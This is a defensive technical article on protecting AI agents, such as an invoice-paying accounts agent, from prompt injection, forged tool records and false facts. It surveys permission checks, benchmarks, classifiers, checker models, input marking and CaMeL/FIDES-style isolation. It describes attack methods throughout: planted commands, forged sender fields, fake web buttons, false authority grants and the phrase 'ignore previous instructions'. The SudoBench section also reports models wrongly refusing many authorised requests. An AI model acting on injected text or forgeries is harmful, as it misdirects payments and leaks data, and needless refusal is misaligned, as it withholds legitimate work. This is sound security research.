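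The code that enforces a rule can still contain ordinary bugs. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment amount of NaN, which means "not a number". Checking whether NaN is greater than any number returns false, so a program that rejects amounts above 5,000 doesn't reject NaN. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the limit.

### What agent frameworks check by default

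Standard frameworks may not include these checks by default. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let the developer choose which tools or actions are available to the agent, but by default none of them compares the values in each call with a policy and blocks the call if they don't match. A framework may check that an account number is text and not a date, but that check would also accept a thief's account number.

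These findings concern defaults at particular versions of the code. Mellafe Zuvic didn't test live services, so Stripe's servers may apply further checks, and developers can add their own. But someone has to add them. ScopeGate's sequence gives an idea of how much that involves. For the accounts agent, it would go roughly like this:

1. Refuse the call if the tool isn't on the company's list.
2. Refuse it if the account isn't among the approved payees.
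3. Refuse it if the amount isn't a finite number between zero and 5,000.
4. Refuse it if it lacks an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeat of the same payment. The key has to come from trusted software rather than the model.
5. Refuse it if any of these checks produces an error.

This takes little code, and the designer can test it without running a model. OpenAI advises placing such controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The ceiling is therefore better placed in the payment service than in the agent's program, because it then applies even if the agent finds another way to reach the service.

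### Rules for each task

Fixed rules suit the accounts agent because it has one narrow job, but they work less well for a general assistant. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that needs to send email when the user asks it to send Alice an update, but not when the user asks for a summary of unread mail. In the second case, an injected command could use the email tool to send data out. If a fixed policy allows everything the assistant needs for all its tasks, it is too loose to stop attacks, but tightening it to fit one task blocks the others.

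Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, which are the values the model fills in. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern of text. Forbidding rules take effect before allowing rules, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error so that the agent tries something else. If the clerk asked the accounts agent to pay Hartmann's open invoice for 4,800 euros, the rules might look like this in outline:

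```
forbid  make_payment    when amount > 5000
allow   read_mailbox    when sender = Hartmann's address on file
allow   look_up_record  when supplier = Hartmann Print
allow   make_payment    when account = Hartmann's account on file
                        and amount = 4800
```

These rules would stop almost everything an attacker might try, but whoever wrote them had to know the supplier and the amount before the agent started. If the clerk asks for "this week's invoices" instead, nobody knows which suppliers have written until the agent reads the mail. The rules must then either allow any supplier and any amount up to 5,000 euros, or change as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write such rules by hand for each step of every possible task.

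They have a language model write the rules instead. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside text. As the agent works, the model may propose a new policy based on what the tools return, and this is where an attacker could influence it. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic by fixed procedures, therefore compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls the current policy allows and A(P′) the set the proposed one allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

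A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy may remove permissions, but additions require approval, which a developer can assign to a person or to a fixed setting. In tests, only 6 percent of updates added permissions, so a person would have few to approve. In the main experiment, which approved all additions automatically, the system reduced the success rate of injected commands on AgentDojo from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent.

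The solver guarantees that a policy narrows, but not that it narrows to the right value. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the agent looks up the user's name on the messaging service Slack, finds "alice", and the policy then allows messages only to Alice. If a forged tool result had given the attacker's name, restricting messages to the attacker would also have counted as narrowing the policy. The accounts agent's policy could likewise narrow from all approved suppliers to the one supplier who forged a record, which would block the correct payment to Hartmann.

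Shi and colleagues state that Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to favour one product among several valid options. It also doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers. The payee list had the same limits, since the accounts agent could still make a wrong payment to an approved supplier or give the clerk bad advice.

A company can combine task rules with permanent ones, such as the payment ceiling. Progent checks the permanent rules first and turns to the task's rules only if no permanent rule applies. A permanent rule that allows payments up to 5,000 euros would therefore approve a payment to the wrong account before Progent reached the narrower rule about Hartmann. The ceiling should instead be a rule that forbids payments over 5,000 euros, as in the outline above.

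### Asking the model to apply the permissions

Precise rules take a lot of work to write, so a designer may instead describe the permissions to the model and let it decide. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, tested how well this works with ten leading models in April and May 2026. The benchmark consists of 135 pairs of scenarios at a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, the user asks the agent to complete the tasks in a memo, including emailing a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo is the same in both scenarios, but the agent's software labels it as coming from a verified colleague in one and an unverified outsider in the other. The agent should send the list in the first case and refuse in the second.

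In other pairs, the user's permissions change instead of the author. A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so always refusing scores zero. These are the average results, as percentages of pairs:

| What the model received | Got both halves right | Carried out both requests | Carried out neither | Carried out only the unauthorised one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 5.8 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
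| The verified source of each text | 20.1 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 2.5 |
| A list of permissions | 45.9 | 15.1 | 37.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 49.3 | 13.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |

The first row doesn't measure judgement, because the model received the same input for both halves of a pair and could pass only through random variation in its answers. But it does reflect how some agents work. The researchers examined OpenClaw and three related systems that connect agents to chat services, and found that none gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do. They also found no check that compares a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that prompted it. OpenClaw's developers say they designed it for one trusted operator, which makes these omissions more reasonable on a personal laptop than in an accounts department.

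With both kinds of information, models refused 86 percent of unauthorised requests, up from 40 percent, but still left more than a third of the authorised ones uncompleted. An outside program that blocked every unauthorised call would raise the share of pairs passed only to 62.9 percent, because it can't make a model take an action it has wrongly refused. Individual models differed in which error they made more often. GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98 percent of unauthorised requests but completed only 33 to 61 percent of authorised ones, while Grok 4.20 completed 79 percent of authorised requests but refused only 32 percent of unauthorised ones.

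Some of the failures on authorised requests may be less serious than they look. In 22 percent of the 500 failures audited, the agent refused because the material, such as personnel data, seemed sensitive. Under the scoring, a verified colleague's memo is enough authority to send a client's contact list, but some companies would want an employee to question that. When the agent had both kinds of information, another 15 percent of such failures occurred because it reached a limit of five turns. Vendors have also released newer models since the spring. But code can look up the same permissions and get the answer right every time, so a designer shouldn't rely on a model's judgement for payments.

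A model that applies permissions can also act on a forged one. When the researchers put a false source label or a false grant of permission inside a document, models acted on it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants. The forgery wouldn't affect code that reads the real list of permissions. Checking whether a document's author had the authority to request an action would be harder, because the code would need a record of which text led to the tool call. That requires labels that follow data through the agent's work.

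SudoBench measures whether models respect authority, not whether they detect falsehoods. A verified colleague can forward false new bank details for Hartmann in good faith, and the correct label on the message would make those details more convincing.

### Combinations to avoid

A designer can also deny the agent certain combinations of abilities, which takes less work than writing precise rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can exploit the combination to make the agent find private data and send it out, as in EchoLeak. Removing any of the three prevents this kind of theft.

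The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged a few months later in *New prompt injection papers*. Suppose the accounts agent could read supplier mail and records but could not pay anyone or send messages, and only answered the clerk's questions. Without an external channel, it would not meet the trifecta's conditions. A stranger's email could still lead it to give the clerk a false account number, and the clerk could make the payment to that account.

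Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes harmful actions into account as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The accounts agent has all three. Meta's email assistant example includes some ways to reduce them, such as reading mail only from trusted senders, or sending messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The list of approved payees applies the second idea to payments.

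Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can cause harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B could act only somewhere harmless, such as an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply addresses harm from an agent's actions, but not harm from false beliefs. A research agent in an isolated environment, with no access to company systems, could still write a report that persuades the company to choose the wrong supplier.

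Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the things the rule doesn't prevent, but calls it a "lower consequence" outcome. For the accounts agent, it could be the most expensive outcome if the clerk copied a false answer about Hartmann's bank into the supplier record.

The rule also applies to one session at a time, while a false memory can last for weeks. The agent could save a false note in a session where it can't make payments, then act on it in a later session where it can but reads no outside mail. Each session on its own seems to satisfy the rule. A strict designer would treat the note as untrusted input, but the agent's program can do this only if it saved the note's source.

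### What the approver sees

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, usually by a person. That person needs a source of information other than the agent. Suppose the accounts agent asks the clerk to approve a payment of 4,800 euros to "Hartmann Print's new account, confirmed by Hartmann today". If a forged record has deceived the agent, the agent repeats the forgery in its own words. The clerk can't detect the mistake from the request alone and may approve a payment that the attacker set up.

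Adding a second approver may not help. Zhu and colleagues use the example of a 100-dollar expense claim that nobody has really approved, where the payment tool requires valid signatures from two of three people. They define an authority cut for an action x, the smallest number of people whose signatures can authorise it:

κ(x) = min |Q|

Here Q is any group of people that the policy accepts. The cut is 1 when one signature is enough. For the expense claim it is 2, so an attacker would have to corrupt two people to obtain valid proof of a false claim. This holds only if each person controls their own credentials and honest people don't sign false claims. If two honest clerks read the same misleading summary from the agent, both may sign without the attacker corrupting anyone. A valid signature shows that an authorised person approved the payment, but not that the reasons for it were true.

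OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, instead of just the name of a familiar service. For a payment, ordinary software should fill in these details from the payment call and the company's own records, without asking the model to describe them:

| The clerk's question | Where the dialog should get the answer |
|---|---|
| Where will the money go? | The account number in the payment call, next to the one on file |
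| Has the account changed? | The supplier record's history, including who made the change and how they verified it |
| Who sent the invoice? | The sender's address from the mail service, with the date of the first message from that address |
| Does the company owe the money? | The matching order and any earlier payments for it |
| What did the agent check? | The log of tools that the agent's program actually ran |

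The agent's explanation can appear below this information, clearly marked as the agent's. For the forged Hartmann record, the dialog would show two different account numbers and a sender the company had never dealt with, so the clerk could stop the payment without knowing anything about prompt injection.

The approval should also cover only what the clerk saw. In Zhu and colleagues' system, an approval is valid only for a specific claim, action and object, and expires after a set time. The payment service could tie the clerk's approval to one invoice, amount and account number, and require a new approval if the agent changed any of them.

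Meta warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it. A clerk who approves 20 correct payments a day has little reason to study the twenty-first dialog. The company should therefore require approval only for unusual cases, such as a recently changed account or an amount that differs from the order. An invoice from Hartmann for the agreed price, payable to the account it has used for years, could go through without approval.

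## Training the model and filtering or marking its inputs

Permissions and approvals limit the damage from a false belief, but they don't make the accounts agent less likely to form one. A designer can try to reduce false beliefs by choosing a model whose developer trained it to resist injection, screening what the model reads and does, or changing how the data looks to the model. Developers built most of these defences to stop commands hidden in data, and some of them do nothing about a forged record or a lie.

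### Teaching a model to ignore commands

Much of the training uses an instruction hierarchy, a fixed order of priority among the sources of text in a model's context, such as the order of roles in OpenAI's Harmony format. Developers train the model on conversations in which a lower-ranking text conflicts with a higher-ranking one, such as a web page that contradicts the user, and reward the model for following the higher-ranking text.

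StruQ splits the prompt into two parts, one for the user's instruction and one for data. Reserved tokens separate the parts, and ordinary software deletes those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't use them to fake an instruction. The developer then trains the model to respond only to the user's instruction, using examples in which the data sometimes contains a planted command.

SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers. For each prompt that contains a planted command, the developer supplies one answer that does the user's task and another that obeys the command. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

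A training example for the accounts agent might be an email with an invoice for 4,800 euros and a hidden instruction to forward the supplier list. If the user asks for the amount due, the model should answer "4,800 euros" and not forward the list.

Developers now generate example injections for training automatically. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of scenarios in which an automated attacker wrote injections aimed at sensitive information. OpenAI trained a separate attacking model, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red was trained through self-play and rewarded for finding successful attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6 but does not include the attacking model in its products.

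### The developers' figures

This training has made injected commands much less effective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of automated indirect attacks, compared with 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. The automated tests come from the GPT-Red programme, which also supplies attacks for training, so they partly measure how well Astra resists an attacker it was trained against.

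The security company Gray Swan ran a more independent test, a public competition in which attackers had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model withstood every attack. The competition wasn't wholly separate from the developers, since the paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Staff of the US and UK governments' AI institutes were also co-authors.

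OpenAI's Gray Swan figure for Astra comes from 1,810 selected attacks covering coding, tool use and computer control. The attacks were designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios. The Decoder reports the Claude figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

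| Model | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, per attempt | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

The progress within each company is clear, but the table is a poor basis for ranking OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. The two companies may have selected different attacks and used different safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The attacks also came from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had tailored them to it.

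Anthropic's most impressive result is for browser agents, where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios, and a browser test doesn't directly measure how a model handles email.

Whether a prompt injection succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reported February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in which all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

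If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of succeeding, the success rate would reach about 95 percent after 15 attempts. The actual rate was lower than that even after 200, which suggests that some scenarios were vulnerable to repeated attacks and others hardly at all. The average is therefore a weak predictor of how vulnerable a particular agent is.

In a case closer to the accounts agent, Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email agent that also ran on Opus 4.6. None of the 6,000 attempts worked. The agent's instructions prohibited it from revealing credentials, changing its own files, running commands or sending data out in response to anything in an email. This is strong evidence that a well-instructed agent can resist crude and moderately clever commands. However, all four rules restrict actions, so none would have stopped the agent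 from believing a false bank detail.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its training of Gemini had significantly lowered attack success without significantly harming ordinary performance. That result predates the Gemini 4 models, so a company considering one of them should ask Google for current figures or run its own test. The GPT and Claude figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026, and Anthropic has released Opus 5.5 since the Opus 5 tests. A buyer needs figures for the exact model, tested in a similar setting and over as many attempts as an attacker could make.

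### Why success against commands may not carry over

All these figures are for injected commands. A model can score perfectly on such tests and still accept a forged sender, because the training teaches it to separate instructions from data, and a forged sender record is data that the model mistakes for other data. Choi and colleagues say that current training methods offer no protection against this kind of mistake.

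They suggest extending the training to separate trusted from untrusted data, and this could plausibly work for properly escaped records. A developer could generate emails that contain imitation records and reward the model for counting only the real ones, since a parser can always supply the correct answer. The training would work less well for a web-page outline in which the attacker has used the real delimiters, because the text might contain nothing that distinguishes a fake button from a real one.

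Training a model to resist lies is even harder. In the example with the 4,800-euro invoice, the model learns to ignore the email's command but use its facts. By that standard, if the email gives a false account number and the user asks where Hartmann wants the money sent, repeating the false number looks correct. The developer can't simply reward the model for distrusting emails, because most invoices are genuine and the text alone may not reveal which are false.

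Liu and colleagues tested attacks on Qwen3-4B as it judged toxic comments. A warning in the prompt cut one command attack's success rate from 55.2 to 7.5 percent, but the success rate of planted criteria fell only from 89.9 to 85.4 percent.

A well-trained model is still worth choosing because it stops many of the easiest attacks without the designer having to build anything. An injected command that gets past it usually leaves an action in the log that nobody asked for, but a successful forgery or lie may leave what looks like an ordinary payment.

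### Filters that scan the input

An input classifier is usually a small model that reads text before the agent does and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program blocks the text or stops the task. Google lists such classifiers among its protections for Gemini, along with removing suspicious web addresses and asking users to confirm certain actions.

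Classifiers flag text that resembles the attacks in their training data. Choi and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 on injected commands and forged records. It detected 326 of the 935 commands (34.9 percent) and none of the 108 records. A forged record has no phrase like "ignore previous instructions", and its sender, subject and body look like the data the mailbox tool normally returns.

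Choi and colleagues suggest training classifiers on fake tool outputs and false metadata. For the accounts agent, such a classifier would probably raise many false alarms on forwarded emails. A forwarded email contains an earlier sender, subject and body inside its own body, so an honest forward from Hartmann's bookkeeper looks much like a forgery. The classifier could flag both for the clerk, but it would have trouble telling them apart.

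False alarms can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks, even when a classifier looks only for commands. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. With no attack under way, an undefended agent completed 85 percent of the tasks. Adding a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa reduced this to 40 percent. The percentages suggest a sample of 40 tasks, in which case the number completed fell from 34 to about 16.

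The same DeBERTa classifier stopped nearly all the injected commands in those tasks, but it made almost no difference in a separate test where the attacker typed directly to the model. A combination of known tricks succeeded 88.9 percent of the time with the classifier and 88.3 percent without it. These results don't show that newer classifiers would fail, but they show why a designer should test a classifier on the agent's own mail and measure both the attacks it misses and the legitimate work it blocks.

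The response to an alarm also matters. In Ying and colleagues' tests, an alarm ended the whole task. If the accounts agent worked that way, a stranger could halt the week's payments by sending one obvious injection. A better design would hold the suspicious email for the clerk and carry on with the rest. The clerk would then notice false alarms as held mail built up, but missed forgeries would not show up in the classifier's log.

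### Checkers that compare actions with the request

Instead of scanning the email, another program can examine what the agent is about to do. Ying and colleagues' AgentVisor uses a second model for this. Before each tool call, the checking model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history of earlier calls. It doesn't receive the raw email, so a command in the email can't address it directly. For the accounts agent, the process would be:

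1. The checker asks whether an accounts agent should be using this tool at all.
2. It asks whether the purpose of the call fits the clerk's request. Forwarding the supplier list would fail, because the clerk asked only for payments.
3. It asks whether the values in the call match what the clerk specified or what earlier steps established. This could catch a payment to a supplier the clerk had excluded.
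4. If the call fails a check, the checker returns the reason, the limits to respect and the original goal. The agent proposes a revised call, and the program executes it.

Ying and colleagues found that models could often recognise an injection when asked directly, yet still acted on it while doing a task. AgentVisor uses that ability in a separate check. In tests against seven known types of hand-written attack, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.65 percent, and the agent completed only 1.45 percent fewer tasks on average than it did undefended. The tests don't show what an attacker who had studied AgentVisor could do. Its last step also looks risky, because the program executes the revised call without checking it again. For payments, the designer should send every revision through the same checks.

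A forged record from Hartmann could pass all the checks. Paying invoices is the agent's job, and the clerk asked for it. In the third check, the checker can compare the account number only with information it has. If the history contains an earlier look-up of Hartmann's supplier record, the checker may notice that the numbers differ. If the agent skipped the look-up because the forged email seemed sufficient, the checker has nothing to compare the number with. If the history includes a summary of the email with the false number, the checker may even treat that number as established.

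A checker that reads the agent's full context can misread a forged record in the same way as the agent. Choi and colleagues tested one such checker, Meta's LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck, on 108 forged records. It allowed the action in 94 cases and asked for human review in 14. It identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14 cases and gave unrelated reasons in the other 13. A clerk who followed the review procedure correctly could therefore investigate the stated reason, find nothing wrong and approve the payment.

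Checkers are still useful against injected commands, which usually lead to actions that don't fit the task. They require at least one more model call for each action they check, and they will block some legitimate steps whose purpose isn't obvious from the request. The designer can help them detect forgeries by giving them the supplier record directly.

### Marking outsiders' text

A designer can also change how data looks so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. Spotlighting marks all text from outside, for instance by placing a special character between its words. In Ying and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of the strongest injected command from 45.1 to 0.3 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 85 to 62.5 percent.

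A simpler measure, the sandwich defence, repeats the user's request after the data. With it, the same attack succeeded 17.6 percent of the time, and ordinary work did not appear to suffer. Both measures help the model follow the user's instructions rather than any in the data. But if the program treats a whole email record as outside text, the sender field supplied by the mail service gets the same mark as the text the sender wrote. If the two give different addresses, the model still has to work out which is real.

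Random identifiers mark the trusted structure instead. In Choi and colleagues' version for JSON, the program adds the same six random characters to each field name and tells the model to trust only fields with that ending. The forged Hartmann message would then look something like this:

```
MESSAGE 1
  sender_f7x9k2:   an unfamiliar address
  subject_f7x9k2:  Question about an invoice
  body_f7x9k2:     Good morning ...
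                   imitation of a new record:
                     sender:  Hartmann's real address
                     body:    our new account is ...
```

The stranger wrote the email before the program chose the characters, so the imitation has the wrong field names. If the program chooses from lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possible endings.

With this defence, the success rate of forgeries in JSON fell from at least 31 percent on every model to between 0 and 3 percent, even when the attacker had the correct ending. The low rate in that case is surprising, since a forgery with the correct ending should look more genuine than one without it. The instruction about trusted fields may have made the models more careful in general. A test with the instruction but no random endings would show how much of the protection comes from each.

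For web pages, the program replaces the numbers that identify buttons and links with random strings. An attacker who doesn't know the string for "Buy Now" can't attach it to a fake "Read More" button. The results depended entirely on whether the attacker had the right string:

| Model | Ordinary numbering | Random, wrong or no guess | Random, correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 0% | 100.0% |
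| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 0% | 100.0% |

When the attacker guessed the random string correctly, the attack worked more often on four of the models than it had under ordinary numbering. A matching string may make a fake button look more authentic, but the number of attacks was small, so the difference could be due to chance. The greater danger is that an attacker could learn the string if the program reused it for weeks, or if the agent quoted raw tool output in a reply. The program should therefore choose a new string for every tool result and remove it from anything the agent sends out.

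The defence did not lower the models' scores on ordinary web questions. On JSON, four of the six models lost at most about one percentage point, but Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 81.2 to 74.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 83.9 to 78.6 percent. The defence requires named fields or numbered elements, so it can't protect a plain document or a page of Markdown, a simple format for headings, lists and links.

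### Why totals remain exposed

Random field names also fail to protect answers that depend on a whole list. Suppose the company owes Hartmann 4,800 euros, and a stranger's email contains a fake second Hartmann invoice for 3,100 euros. If the clerk asks who sent a particular invoice, the model looks for a sender field with the right ending and can ignore the fake. If the clerk asks for the total owed, the model goes through everything that looks like an invoice and may answer 7,900 euros. It can include the fake invoice's amount despite the wrong ending because it doesn't need to look up any single named field.

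When Choi and colleagues tested random identifiers in complete agents, more than a quarter of the forgeries still worked, and the successful ones typically followed this pattern. In one type of attack, the agent included a forged transaction when it totaled an account's history.

Ordinary code can avoid the error. A parser finds only one message in the stranger's email, so the program can count the records, add up the amounts from the proper fields, and give the model the total. If the designer wants the model to do the arithmetic, the program can at least compare the number of invoices in the model's answer with the number the parser found. A mismatch would reveal a forgery even if the total looked plausible.

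Random identifiers don't protect against false claims in a correctly formatted record. If a thief writes from Hartmann's real mailbox, the sender field contains Hartmann's address and ends with the right identifier, even if the message is false.

### Removing delimiter characters

Sanitising goes further than escaping and deletes the characters in outsiders' text that could help it imitate a record. Because models also accept substitutes for the real delimiters, Choi and colleagues had to remove a wide range of characters, including several kinds of quotation mark and bracket. These are the results:

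| Model | JSON utility, before and after | JSON attacks that still worked | Web utility, before and after | Web attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 67.9% | 3.0% | 97.8% → 68.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.0% → 70.5% | 0% | 97.8% → 73.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% → 71.4% | 0% | 100.0% → 75.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% → 70.5% | 1.5% | 100.0% → 77.8% | 26.7% |
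| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% → 69.6% | 1.5% | 97.8% → 67.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% → 72.3% | 3.0% | 97.8% → 80.6% | 18.3% |

Utility falls because legitimate text, such as web addresses and file paths, uses the same characters. In accounts, the defence could itself introduce serious errors. Some businesses write negative amounts in parentheses, so removing the parentheses would turn a credit of (480.00) into a charge of 480.00. Removing the dollar sign, another substitute that worked in the forgeries, could leave an American supplier's invoice without its currency.

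These errors can appear without an attack, so a designer can find them by running old invoices through the sanitiser and comparing the results with the payments the company made. In these tests, random field names gave about the same protection on JSON and spoiled far fewer answers, so they are the better default for that format.

Sanitising makes more sense for fields that never need unusual characters, such as invoice numbers with a fixed pattern. An attacker then has almost no way to imitate a record in those fields, and the amounts and links in the rest of the email stay intact.

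## Separating planning from the reading of untrusted data

Even with training, filters and marking, the same model reads a stranger's email and decides what to pay. A designer can instead split these jobs between components, so that the one choosing the actions never sees the email. The resulting guarantees hold however persuasive an attacker's text is, but they cover less than a buyer might assume.

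### A plan made before the data arrives

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts agent to pay Hartmann Print's open invoice. In the simplest design, a model writes out every step before the program opens the mailbox:

```
1  email   = newest message from Hartmann's address on file
2  amount  = the total in email
3  account = the account in Hartmann's supplier record
4  pay amount to account
```

Ordinary code then carries out the steps in order. A command in the email to forward the supplier list has no effect, because the plan has no forwarding step and the model that wrote the plan has already finished running.

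Step 2 is the difficult one. Invoices come in many layouts, so finding the total usually requires a language model. If the planning model reads the email to find the total, an attacker can influence the planning again.

The design also needs a task whose steps don't depend on what the data turns out to contain. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define such tasks precisely. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would solve the task when the mailbox and records are in state d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d:

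⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

Paying a named supplier's open invoice meets this condition if the program can pass the amount along without showing it to the planner. Doing whatever this week's emails require does not, because one email may call for a payment and another for a phone call.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed giving the reading to a second model. The planner takes the clerk's request and can call tools. The quarantined reader works on untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. They would handle Hartmann's invoice like this:

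1. The planner requests the newest email from Hartmann. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1, and tells the planner only that name.
2. The planner requests the total in $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the reader.
3. The controller stores the reader's answer as $VAR2, again without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner requests a payment of $VAR2 to the account on file, and the controller fills in the amount.

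An attacker may take complete control of the reader, but the reader can't call a tool and its words never reach the planner. Willison allowed one exception, for when the reader has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice" or "reminder". The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", partly because a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection. The design also doesn't protect the clerk from a false summary, since the controller displays whatever the reader wrote.

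Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and explains that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner decides to find the address and then send the document. But the reader extracts the address from the notes, and an attacker who has tampered with them can make it return a different one. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the plan was correct.

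### CaMeL: labels that follow the values

The researchers' answer was CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values it derived from which others. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the labels on each value as a list of its sources and a list of people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their labels, then allows the call or refuses it with a reason.

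Suppose the planner writes a careless program for Hartmann's invoice:

```
email   = newest_email(supplier = "Hartmann Print")
invoice = reader("Find the amount and account number", email)
make_payment(account = invoice.account,
             amount  = invoice.amount)
```

The company's policy requires the account number in a payment to come from the supplier record. The label on the number develops as follows:

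| Step | What the interpreter does | Source label |
|---|---|---|
| `newest_email` | Stores the body of the email | Outside sender |
| `reader` | Stores the account number that the reader found in the body | Outside sender, by way of the reader |
| `make_payment` | Compares the label on `account` with the policy | Outside sender, so the policy refuses the payment |

The interpreter sets these labels from the history of the computation. A sentence in the email claiming that the number comes from the supplier record therefore has no effect on them. The planner can satisfy the policy by looking up the account:

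```
email   = newest_email(supplier = "Hartmann Print")
invoice = reader("Find the amount", email)
record  = look_up_record("Hartmann Print")
make_payment(account = record.account,
             amount  = invoice.amount)
```

Now the account number carries the label of the supplier record, and the payment can go ahead. The amount still comes from an outsider, so the company needs a separate rule for it, such as checking it against the order.

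CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens, according to published results summarised in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

### FIDES: planning one step at a time

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after the previous one has finished. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the program combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value is, and only people who may read both values may read it.

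These rules are too restrictive for an ordinary agent, where everything the model has read influences its next decision. Once the model reads one email from a supplier, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a strict policy would block every payment it later proposes. FIDES avoids this by hiding only the untrusted parts from the planner. The planner might see an email's message number and the sender's address, but a variable name in place of the body.

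Labelling each field also helps with a broader request, such as paying "this week's invoices". The clerk's request no longer names the supplier, so the planner might take the name from the body of each email and look up the matching record. The account number would come from the company's own files, but an outsider's email would have determined which record was used. FIDES therefore gives a tool's result the labels of both the tool's arguments and the data it read, so the account number is labelled untrusted.

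The planner can avoid this by looking up the record with the sender's address, which counts as trusted if the mail server authenticates senders. An imitation record in the body of the email can't change that address, because ordinary code separated the fields before any model read them. (How well such designs resist forged records in practice is a matter for testing.)

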